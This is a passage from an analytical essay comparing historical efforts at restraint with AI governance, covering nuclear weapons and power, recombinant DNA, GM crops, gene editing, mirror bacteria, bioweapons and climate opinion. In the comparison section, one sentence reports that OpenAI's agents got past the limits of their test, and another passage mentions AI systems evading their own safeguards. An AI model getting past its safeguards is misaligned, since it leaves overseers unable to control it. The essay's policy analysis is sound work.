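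Governments couldn't verify a complete test ban in 1963, but detection is much better now. A worldwide network of stations monitors tremors and sound waves and samples the air, and it has detected all six North Korean tests. The network was built to enforce a 1996 treaty against all nuclear explosions, which is still not in force because several countries, including the United States and China, have been unwilling to ratify it.

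### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop alone. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt by both sides. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% against.

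Many supporters also took action. Nearly a million people joined a rally in New York on 12 June 1982, and more than 2.3 million signed petitions. The rally was the largest political rally in American history up to that time, but it drew only about 0.4% of the population, far short of Chenoweth's 3.5%. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in all but Arizona. In New Jersey it received 66% of the vote in a non-binding referendum, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*. Ranney (1983) calculated that turnout averaged 37.6% for the November freeze referendums, slightly below the 40.2% for referendums of all kinds.

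Congress was harder to win over. A freeze resolution failed in the House of Representatives by two votes in 1982, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*. On 4 May 1983 the House passed a non-binding version by 278 votes to 149. President Ronald Reagan's supporters had added a condition ending any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate rejected the freeze. Reagan had meanwhile announced a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which offered voters another answer to their fear of nuclear war. He won re-election in 1984 and never negotiated a freeze.

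Wittner argues that the movement nevertheless succeeded. David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled that many in the White House saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the defence programme. In April 1982, weeks after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), Jeffrey Knopf also found that protest had pushed the administration towards negotiations.

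Other historians credit different causes. Peter Schweizer argued in *Reagan's War* (2002) that the American arms build-up put the Soviet Union under unbearable strain. In *The Great Transition* (1994), the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff gave most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985.

The order of events helps to separate these explanations. Reagan changed his language three years before Gorbachev took office, so Gorbachev can't have caused that change. But the American movement had dwindled by December 1987, when the two countries signed their first major agreement, which eliminated their medium-range land-based missiles. The build-up alone doesn't explain the agreement either, because earlier Soviet leaders faced the same build-up and walked out of talks in 1983. The movement probably made Reagan readier to negotiate, and Gorbachev then made agreement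 possible.

The movement may have shaped part of Gorbachev's position. Wittner points out that he met Western campaigners often and followed their advice when he halted Soviet tests. Gorbachev also had a troubled economy and good reasons to cut military spending. The two governments made deep cuts, but they kept thousands of warheads and later built new missiles to carry them, so Wittner goes too far when he says the freeze campaign achieved its objectives.

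### The nuclear taboo and its experiments

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even against opponents that had none. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using one. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a norm that makes using nuclear weapons almost unthinkable. Her evidence includes records of American leaders who felt constrained by public opposition. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that the government would have to break down the taboo. The main rival explanations are that leaders feared retaliation or saw little military use for the weapons.

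*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans regard nuclear weapons as unthinkable, and so reject them even when they would work better than the alternative. In its scenario, al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria, and the United States could attack the site with conventional or nuclear missiles. When both were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and the conventional strike had 45%, about half preferred the nuclear strike.

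Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated the American decision of 1945 in a July 2015 survey. Respondents read a scenario in which Iran had attacked a US warship and the resulting war had already killed thousands of Americans. The president could invade, which would kill 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. Each respondent read about one of three kinds of bombing. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* gives the shares of respondents who supported the conventional strike and the smaller nuclear one.

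| Strike on the city | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | Just under half |

About 60% said they would approve if the president ordered the strike that killed 2 million, so some people who preferred the invasion would still have supported him. In another version, the United States could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader stay on as a purely spiritual figure. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that 41.1% chose this deal and 40.3% still preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people.

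Ordinary polls, unlike the experiment, had suggested that the public was turning against the use of nuclear weapons. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that approval of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell from 85% in 1945 to 46% in 2015. But people could disapprove of a past bombing without giving anything up, whereas the experiment had them weigh civilian lives against those of American soldiers. Many polls on AI safety also measure approval without presenting a tradeoff.

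The preference for saving soldiers depends on how the choice is presented. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports an experiment on 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024 that varied the number of soldiers at risk from 100 to 40,000. Support for a nuclear strike rose with that number, but it was already substantial at 100. A strike that saved 8,000 soldiers also won more support when it reduced American losses to zero than when it reduced them from 20,000 to 12,000. People who at first rejected a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians could come to accept it as the lesser evil when compared with one that would kill 2 million.

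Other experiments have found more restraint. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reviews several in which support for nuclear use fell after people read about the laws of war or a vivid description of the aftermath. Support was also low for strikes on North Korea, which could strike back. A survey in Russia, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, found that approval of nuclear use against NATO hadn't changed significantly since before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, despite threats from Russian politicians and commentators.

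Sagan and Valentino later tested which arguments against nuclear use hold up against counterarguments. Moral and legal arguments had only small effects. A warning that other countries might follow the American example reduced support for nuclear use even after people had read counterarguments, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. Press and colleagues had also found that opponents of nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent. That fear is a more practical motive than the one Tannenwald describes, and it could disappear if people thought a precedent didn't matter.

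Smetana and colleagues also tested whether public opinion influences officials. They asked 103 British members of parliament and 826 American and British government employees to imagine advising their leader after an Iranian chemical attack on their country's troops. Some read that about 80% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that about 80% opposed it.

| Respondents | Likely to advise a nuclear strike if the public opposed it | If the public supported it |
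|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

The result for the members of parliament fell just short of statistical significance, probably because there were so few of them. The effect was weaker in a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. None of the respondents would make such a decision in reality, and most were not senior officials. Still, the experiment suggests that a public can restrain its leaders or encourage them, depending on what it wants at the time. *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) argues that non-use may depend on leaders' restraint, because public support for nuclear weapons is high and easy to change.

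These experiments weaken the idea that eight decades of nuclear restraint rest on the public's good values, because the same people can sincerely oppose nuclear war and support a nuclear strike once their own soldiers are in danger. They don't refute Tannenwald, however. A norm can bind presidents and generals even if most voters don't share it, and a person who supports a strike in a survey may hesitate if the target is a real city. *Nuclear Shibboleths* also argues that the theory behind the experiments makes past restraint harder to understand.

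### A treaty without the nuclear powers

On 7 July 2017, 122 governments voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans their development, possession and use. The treaty came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined. Surveys have found that people in several Western democracies want their governments to join, including in some countries where many people would support a nuclear strike in a crisis.

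None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and the treaty hasn't led any of them to give up a warhead. It may have made the weapons less respectable, since some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in the companies that make them. But only those nine countries have warheads to give up, so adding more non-nuclear members does little to reduce the risk from the countries that haven't joined.

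Most of the older treaties, which did bind nuclear powers, have ended. The United States withdrew from the 1987 missile agreement in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty to limit the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. No movement on the scale of the Freeze tried to save the treaty. China, which never accepted such limits, has been expanding its arsenal.

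### Votes against nuclear power

Voters have had more direct success against nuclear power. Austria finished its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, in 1978. Protests had grown during construction, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, called a referendum for 5 November. Opponents won with 50.5% of the vote, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month, and the plant has never operated.

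The vote wasn't purely about nuclear safety. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some of his opponents may have voted against the plant to force him out. He stayed in office, and his party increased its majority the following year. Austria could also manage without the plant, because it gets much of its electricity from rivers and could build a coal-fired station nearby. Still, the majority against the plant was tiny, and no Austrian government has started the reactor in the nearly half a century since.

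Italy already had working reactors when it voted on three questions about nuclear policy in November 1987, eighteen months after the Chernobyl disaster. The questions were fairly narrow, covering matters such as payments to towns that accepted power stations, but majorities of 72% to 81% voted against the rules that supported the industry. The government treated this as a rejection of nuclear power and had closed the last reactors by 1990. A later government tried to revive the programme, but about 94% of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster.

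Both Italian votes followed an accident abroad, so it is hard to say what people would have chosen without one. The ban depends on continued support. In 2025 the Italian government approved a draft law to bring nuclear power back, citing newer reactor designs and the need for secure energy.

Italy and Austria are the clearest cases of a majority stopping a technology, but each stopped it only within its own borders. Italy imports electricity from France, which generates most of its power in reactors. In 2000 the Czech Republic opened a nuclear power station at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from the Austrian border, despite Austrian protests. Austrians therefore still face the risk from a neighbour's reactors, even though they refuse to run their own.

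### Locks, accounts and inspectors

The people who have kept nuclear weapons under control have also relied on engineering. Around 1960 the United States kept many of its weapons at bases in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft with a lone American sentry nearby. In 1962 Kennedy ordered engineers to fit them with locks called permissive action links, which keep a weapon from working until somebody enters a code. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. With a six-digit code and ten attempts, for example, a thief's chance of guessing correctly would be:

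10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.001%

Other devices guard against accidents. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps as it fell, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. Public opposition to nuclear war could not have prevented one at that point.

A lock's effectiveness still depends on the people who use it. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force disliked having codes on its long-range missiles and kept every code set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this. If Blair is right, the people in charge deliberately made a working safeguard useless.

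Inspectors make it harder for further countries to build a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear material. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements:

missing material = starting stock + received − shipped − final stock

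Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 1,100 kg and has 394 kg left. The missing 6 kg is less than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. But if the plant's measurements of the 1,000 kg it received are off by 1%, the error is 10 kg, which could hide the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and surprise visits.

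Inspectors who check only declared sites can't find material hidden elsewhere. Before 1991, Iraq passed its inspections while secretly working on a bomb. The IAEA has since gained wider access in countries that accept stricter rules, and it tests dust for traces of hidden work. Even then, inspectors can report a violation but can't stop a determined government. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

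Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s, but today nine do. Inspections are only part of the reason. American protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb of their own. Japan's public strongly opposed having one, but because Japan also had American protection, we can't tell from its case whether public commitment alone would have been enough.

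### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI resembles nuclear technology in that few actors can build it and its largest sites are hard to hide. Public opinion is also similar, as 72% of Americans in a 2023 YouGov poll favoured slowing AI, the same share that supported the Freeze. The Freeze had far larger crowds and many more referendums behind it, but still did not get the agreement it asked for. A popular majority for slowing AI will therefore probably influence what leaders say sooner than what they build.

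The test ban is a more hopeful precedent, because the public could see evidence of the harm. Measurements of fallout in baby teeth gave parents a number they could understand. Attacks by AI agents on real companies could make the risks of AI similarly clear if investigators publish what happened and how often. But governments removed the harm that people had noticed and continued the arms race with underground tests. AI companies could likewise fix the failures that make the news while they keep building more capable systems.

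The comparison with AI is weakest for the norm against using nuclear weapons. Using a nuclear weapon is a single act that everyone would notice, and a government gains nothing by firing one in peacetime. An AI company, however, earns money from daily use of its systems, and nobody may know which release is dangerous. A norm against releasing dangerous AI would therefore need tests that identify dangerous systems before release.

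Unlike a bomb, an AI system can also act against its own safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did when they got past the limits of their test. Developers therefore need safeguards that work against the system as well as against thieves. A thief can copy a stolen AI model as often as he likes, which he can't do with a bomb. Inspectors can measure plutonium by the kilogram, but because models are so easy to copy, they would have to count chips instead.

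Any country could give up frontier AI as Austria gave up nuclear power. It could refuse to host data centres or let anyone train large models there, and still buy AI services from abroad, as Italy buys French electricity. This would restrain the technology at home. But Austria's power companies could give up reactors without losing their home market to foreign rivals, and a reactor accident does most of its damage in one region. A country that gave up frontier AI would still be exposed to systems built elsewhere that could act anywhere over the internet.

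Nuclear negotiators also had time, because the amount of plutonium a bomb needed barely changed during the more than eight years of talks that led to the test ban. At the rate Epoch AI's researchers estimated, the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability would halve twelve times in eight years. If negotiating limits on AI took that long, a developer could by then reach the same level with about one four-thousandth of the computing power the parties had set out to limit.

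## Genetic engineering and biological weapons

Genetic engineering began mostly in university laboratories, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. The first people who could restrain genetic engineering were therefore the scientists who had invented it. Consumers and governments later tried to restrain it by other means, with different results.

### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. They called the product recombinant DNA and usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some feared that a modified strain would escape and spread drug resistance or cancer.

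In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to develop the technique and so were postponing work they were unusually well placed to do. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

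The scientists who proposed a moratorium on some recombinant DNA research asked colleagues to wait only until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it, but we can know that only about open research. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) points out that the Soviet Union had already launched a secret project to use recombinant DNA in weapons.

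In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), they agreed that most experiments could go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. Physical barriers ranged from lab coats to airlocks and filtered air. Biological barriers were weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments still had to wait, including copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

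The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. They ranked physical containment from P1 to P4 and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, on average only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. A ten-litre culture can hold roughly 10¹³ bacteria, so if all of them escaped:

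survivors = 10¹³ × 10⁻⁸ = 100,000

If physical barriers let only one bacterium in a million escape (an invented figure), the expected number of survivors falls to 0.1. Neither barrier would have been enough alone, but their effects multiply.

The pause therefore gave scientists time to work out technical controls, and it ended after about seven months, when they had agreed on the safeguards. Such a pause is much easier to keep than a permanent ban, because nobody has to give up the work for good. The NIH could also withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines. Within a few years experience suggested that the dangers were small, so the episode did not test how long scientists would hold back from something both dangerous and profitable.

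### A city council steps in

The scientists had planned to supervise themselves. In June 1976, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned from a newspaper story that Harvard wanted to build a laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts the hearings he then called. Vellucci asked whether such work would be safer in an isolated place than in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

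In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium. The moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time by a group of left-wing scientists critical of the research. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

The Cambridge City Council also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. The board concluded that the research could continue under rules stricter than the federal ones. In February 1977, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council had adopted the board's recommendations and rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. The council required laboratories to write a manual of their procedures and prohibited P4 work.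 David Baltimore, who had helped to organise both the pause and Asilomar, wrote to the provost of MIT that "We need to be cloning now" and complained that the city forbade research the NIH allowed.

Companies took no NIH money, so the federal guidelines didn't bind them, but local rules did. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, chose Cambridge in 1980 despite its strict ordinance. The company wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and one of its executives said Cambridge had already settled its dispute over the work, while nearby cities might still ban it. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had passed their own rules. These cases suggest that an industry can accept strict rules if it knows what they are.

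Cambridge also became less cautious when it had something to gain. In 1982 Vellucci privately told another company's chief executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the firm in the city for its jobs and taxes. No citizens came to oppose Biogen's expansion that year. Some may have learned that the work was safer than they had feared, but Scheffler gives at least as much weight to the money.

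### Who was missing from Asilomar

*CRISPR Democracy*, a critique of the Asilomar meeting in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Journalists and a few lawyers attended, but no representatives of the public did. Berg later admitted that the scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", a remark quoted in *Trust in Science*. When the NIH held a hearing on its guidelines in 1976, one prominent biologist warned that researchers might seem to have a vested interest in the rules. The NIH then issued them largely as the experts had proposed, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

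The organisers also left biological warfare and ethics off the agenda. Baltimore told the meeting that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that they hadn't come to discuss it. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how public debate then moved from whether scientists should ever engineer human beings to escaped microbes and who should regulate them.

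Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation gave scientists autonomy in the short run but led to distrust later. *CRISPR Democracy* treats the fight over modified crops as the public reopening questions that Asilomar had excluded, such as the release of organisms into fields and the effects on farmers.

The critics are right about who was absent from Asilomar, but their explanation of the crop dispute is weaker. American scientists dominated the meeting, yet American farmers and shoppers accepted modified crops with much less resistance. Cambridge also supports the critics, because ordinary residents who got a say there studied the evidence for months and let the research continue. The scientists' fear of the public seems to have been exaggerated.

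### European shoppers and modified crops

Genetically modified soya from the United States reached Europe in late 1996, mixed with ordinary soya and mostly unlabelled. In March of that year, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of saying beef was safe. This gave Europeans a fresh reason to doubt officials who said a new food was harmless.

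In a Eurobarometer survey published in 2001, 71% of people in the European Union said they did not want genetically modified food, and 95% wanted the right to choose. The British supermarket chain Iceland had already responded to such objections by removing modified ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and Tesco announced similar moves in 1999. Sainsbury's had been selling clearly labelled paste made from modified tomatoes since 1996. It was cheaper than ordinary paste and sold well at first, so some shoppers' objections hardened only after the subject became controversial.

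This boycott avoided much of the difficulty that Olson described. A shopper gave up almost nothing by choosing another tin, and a supermarket that dropped modified ingredients could still buy ordinary ones. Someone who stops using a useful chatbot loses much more.

Governments followed. The EU approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, and in June 1999 five member states said they would block approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals but did not decide whether the crops were safe.

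By 2004, American farmers were planting modified varieties on about 85% of their soya fields. Shoppers had little opportunity to object, because the law didn't require labels. In a 2006 poll for the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, only 26% of Americans thought they had ever eaten genetically modified food, although most processed food contained modified ingredients.

European restraint also extended only to labelled products. Europe's farmers still import large quantities of soya for animal feed, much of it genetically modified, and EU law requires no label on the resulting meat, milk or eggs. Shoppers who refuse modified tomato paste therefore unknowingly buy food from animals fed modified soya.

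The restraint did not match the health risk very well. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of EU-funded research and concluded that genetically modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence that the crops on sale were worse for people's health, but found that heavy reliance on weedkiller-tolerant crops had produced resistant weeds. Europeans who objected to the power of seed companies or the effects on farmland had better grounds than those who feared poisoning. Caution was reasonable in 1998, when nobody had such long experience with these crops, but keeping most of the restrictions for another two decades is harder to justify on health grounds.

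Public concern about genetically modified food faded before EU law changed. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, 27% of respondents named genetically modified ingredients among their main worries about food, well behind antibiotic and pesticide residues. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament passed looser rules for plants made with newer gene-editing methods, by 431 votes to 201 with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026).

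The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains that the rules depend on the finished plant rather than how it was made. Plants with a few changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials verify them. Plants with more complex changes, and those that tolerate weedkiller or make their own insecticide, stay under the old rules. This follows the evidence on risk more closely. But only the seed needs a label for plants in the lighter category, which lets farmers avoid them but not shoppers. Organic farmers, who may not use either kind, have objected to the missing labels and to patents on seeds. The new law will apply two years after it takes effect, and European consumers will then lose much of the information that made their boycott possible.

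### Cloned and edited humans

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many governments soon banned human cloning. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child since. The norm against human cloning may be part of the reason, but very few people want a cloned child, and the method was so unreliable that Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts.

Heritable gene editing is a harder test of a norm, because some parents might want it. It changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on to its own children. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed rules worldwide and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with such an embryo, and none expressly permitted it.

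In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Doctors already had safer ways to keep a father from passing on the virus, and the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy. A third edited child was born in 2019. Scientists around the world condemned him, his university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China later made the practice a specific crime.

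The norm did not stop He Jiankui, although he was punished for breaking it. He had told several scientists abroad about his plans, and some objected privately, but none alerted the public or the Chinese authorities in time. He also believed that he was doing good, which makes this a plain case of the unilateralist's curse. His punishment probably discouraged others. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, but did not go ahead after officials called it premature. No other scientist has confirmed a birth from an edited embryo since. But a norm that works only after the first offence would not protect against a technology whose first misuse could be a catastrophe.

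The demand is growing. In 2025 Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had raised almost $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its backers included OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics, a New York start-up, announced similar aims. Both companies said they would begin with research. That May, three international and American organisations for gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. The US Congress also prevents the country's drug regulator from considering trials, but a company could look for another country more willing to allow them.

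The dispute over who should decide has also returned. In *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019) objected to leaving the agenda to a commission convened by scientific academies. Investors don't depend on scientists for their careers, so they may worry less about an academy's disapproval than He Jiankui's university did.

### Holding back from mirror life

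In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium from spreading through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought nobody could build one for at least a decade. Some of them had been working towards making one and gave up that goal.

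Others soon supported them. The fiftieth anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 led to 27 published statements on governing biotechnology, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Mirror life was among their subjects, MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar* notes. A UNESCO bioethics committee also recommended a moratorium in 2025. Scientists still disagree about which research to restrict. Few people want to ban single mirror molecules, which may make durable medicines. A mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery would help produce such medicines, but it would also be a step toward creating a mirror bacterium.

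This restraint is more ambitious than the one in 1974, because its supporters don't expect better laboratories to make the work safe. It also requires little sacrifice, because the scientists raised the alarm before anyone had built a business or a career on mirror bacteria, and chemists can make small mirror molecules without them. AI researchers who want restraint, by contrast, are asking companies to give up something they already sell.

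### A weapons treaty without inspectors

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, partly through the influence of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and almost every country has joined.

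The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does today. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then expanded its secret weapons programme until tens of thousands of people were working at dozens of sites, many disguised as civilian research centres.

The first strong sign of the Soviet programme was an accident in 1979, when at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, which Meselson found plausible when he investigated in the 1980s. The truth about the programme came mainly from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its scale. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, which had breached the Biological Weapons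 Convention for almost two decades. That year Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk that traced the deaths to a plume of anthrax from a military site.

Ken Alibek, a senior official of the programme who defected in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited American sites and found no programme. Without inspections, each side could assume the worst of the other. In the 1990s governments negotiated a system of visits and declarations, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the system would fail to catch violators and would expose secrets from companies and US defensive research.

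That objection has some force, because nuclear inspectors can count material by the kilogram, but bacteria multiply, and a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons plant. Even so, other governments had little reason to trust a treaty with no way to detect a programme of that size. Most of them probably complied because they saw little use for the weapons, which are hard to control and could infect their own soldiers.

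### The conditions under which restraint held

The cases differ in how many people could break the restraint, how much anyone wanted to, and whether outsiders would notice.

| Restraint | Able actors | Demand | Would outsiders notice a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on recombinant DNA | Few laboratories | Strong | Usually, when scientists published | Held for seven months in open research |
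| Modified food in Europe | Many farmers and food companies | Weak among shoppers | Yes, if the food had a label | Held in shops but not in animal feed |
| Human cloning | Few | Very weak | Probably, after a birth | No confirmed breach |
| Heritable gene editing | Many laboratories | Growing | Only after a birth | Breached, then punished |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | Weak | Uncertain | Untested |
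| Biological weapons | Many governments | Weak in most, strong in Moscow | Rarely | A huge secret breach |

Weak demand for the research seems to matter most to whether restraint lasts. It helps explain why human cloning stopped almost everywhere, whereas the scientists of 1974, who badly wanted to continue, paused their research for only a few months. It helped the 1974 pause that few people could do the work, because most of them knew one another and relied on the same source of money. Small numbers didn't help restrain the Soviet government, which could hide its work and reward the scientists who did it. The effect of professional sanctions also depends on who controls scientists' careers. He Jiankui lost his laboratory through such sanctions, but a Soviet weapons scientist would have risked his by refusing to take part.

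Few actors can build frontier AI, but demand for it is enormous. Outsiders can see the products but usually can't see what makes a model dangerous. No licensing body can bar an AI researcher from the field, and a researcher fired for recklessness may soon find another job. Private investors pay for most of the work, so governments lack the leverage the NIH had over biologists, although they could use their control over chips and public contracts in a similar way.

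The 1974 pause is still the most useful precedent for developers who want to stop temporarily, because it came with conditions for starting again. Biologists could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory and set a limit of one in 100 million, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for an AI system that might get past its own safeguards. An AI pause with the same kind of condition could therefore last for years, with far more money at stake than in 1974.

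## Climate change and the ozone layer

Restraint in biotechnology lasted longest when it meant giving up something few people wanted. Fossil fuels are a much harder case, because almost everyone depends on them for heat, transport or work. A very large majority also want governments to limit the warming these fuels cause, so climate policy is the clearest test of what wide agreement can achieve against strong demand.

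### A worldwide majority

The economist Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries four questions about global warming, as part of the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022. Of the respondents, 89% said their government should do more to fight global warming, 86% said people in their country should try to fight it, and 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to help fight it.

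That question specifies a cost, and the answers seem to predict behaviour. In a separate American sample, people who said they would give the 1% donated 43% more to a climate charity than the others. But nobody in the worldwide survey had to pay, and willingness was lowest in the richest fifth of countries, which have the most emissions to cut. It averaged 62% there and 78% in the poorest fifth.

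Respondents also guessed how many out of 100 people in their country would give the 1%. The average guess was 43, or 26 too low, and people guessed too low on average in every country. This is pluralistic ignorance on a world scale, and it may discourage action. For each percentage point by which someone's guess was higher, that person was 0.46 points more likely to be willing to give. If the guess causes the willingness, correcting the error would raise willingness by:

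26 × 0.46 ≈ 12 percentage points

That would take it from 69% to about 81%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of the influence runs the other way: people who are willing to give may assume that others are too.

### Emissions and the Paris Agreement in 2026

Emissions have not fallen to match these views. In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as the year before, according to the UN Environment Programme's annual assessment, which Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments aim to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each government sets its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it.

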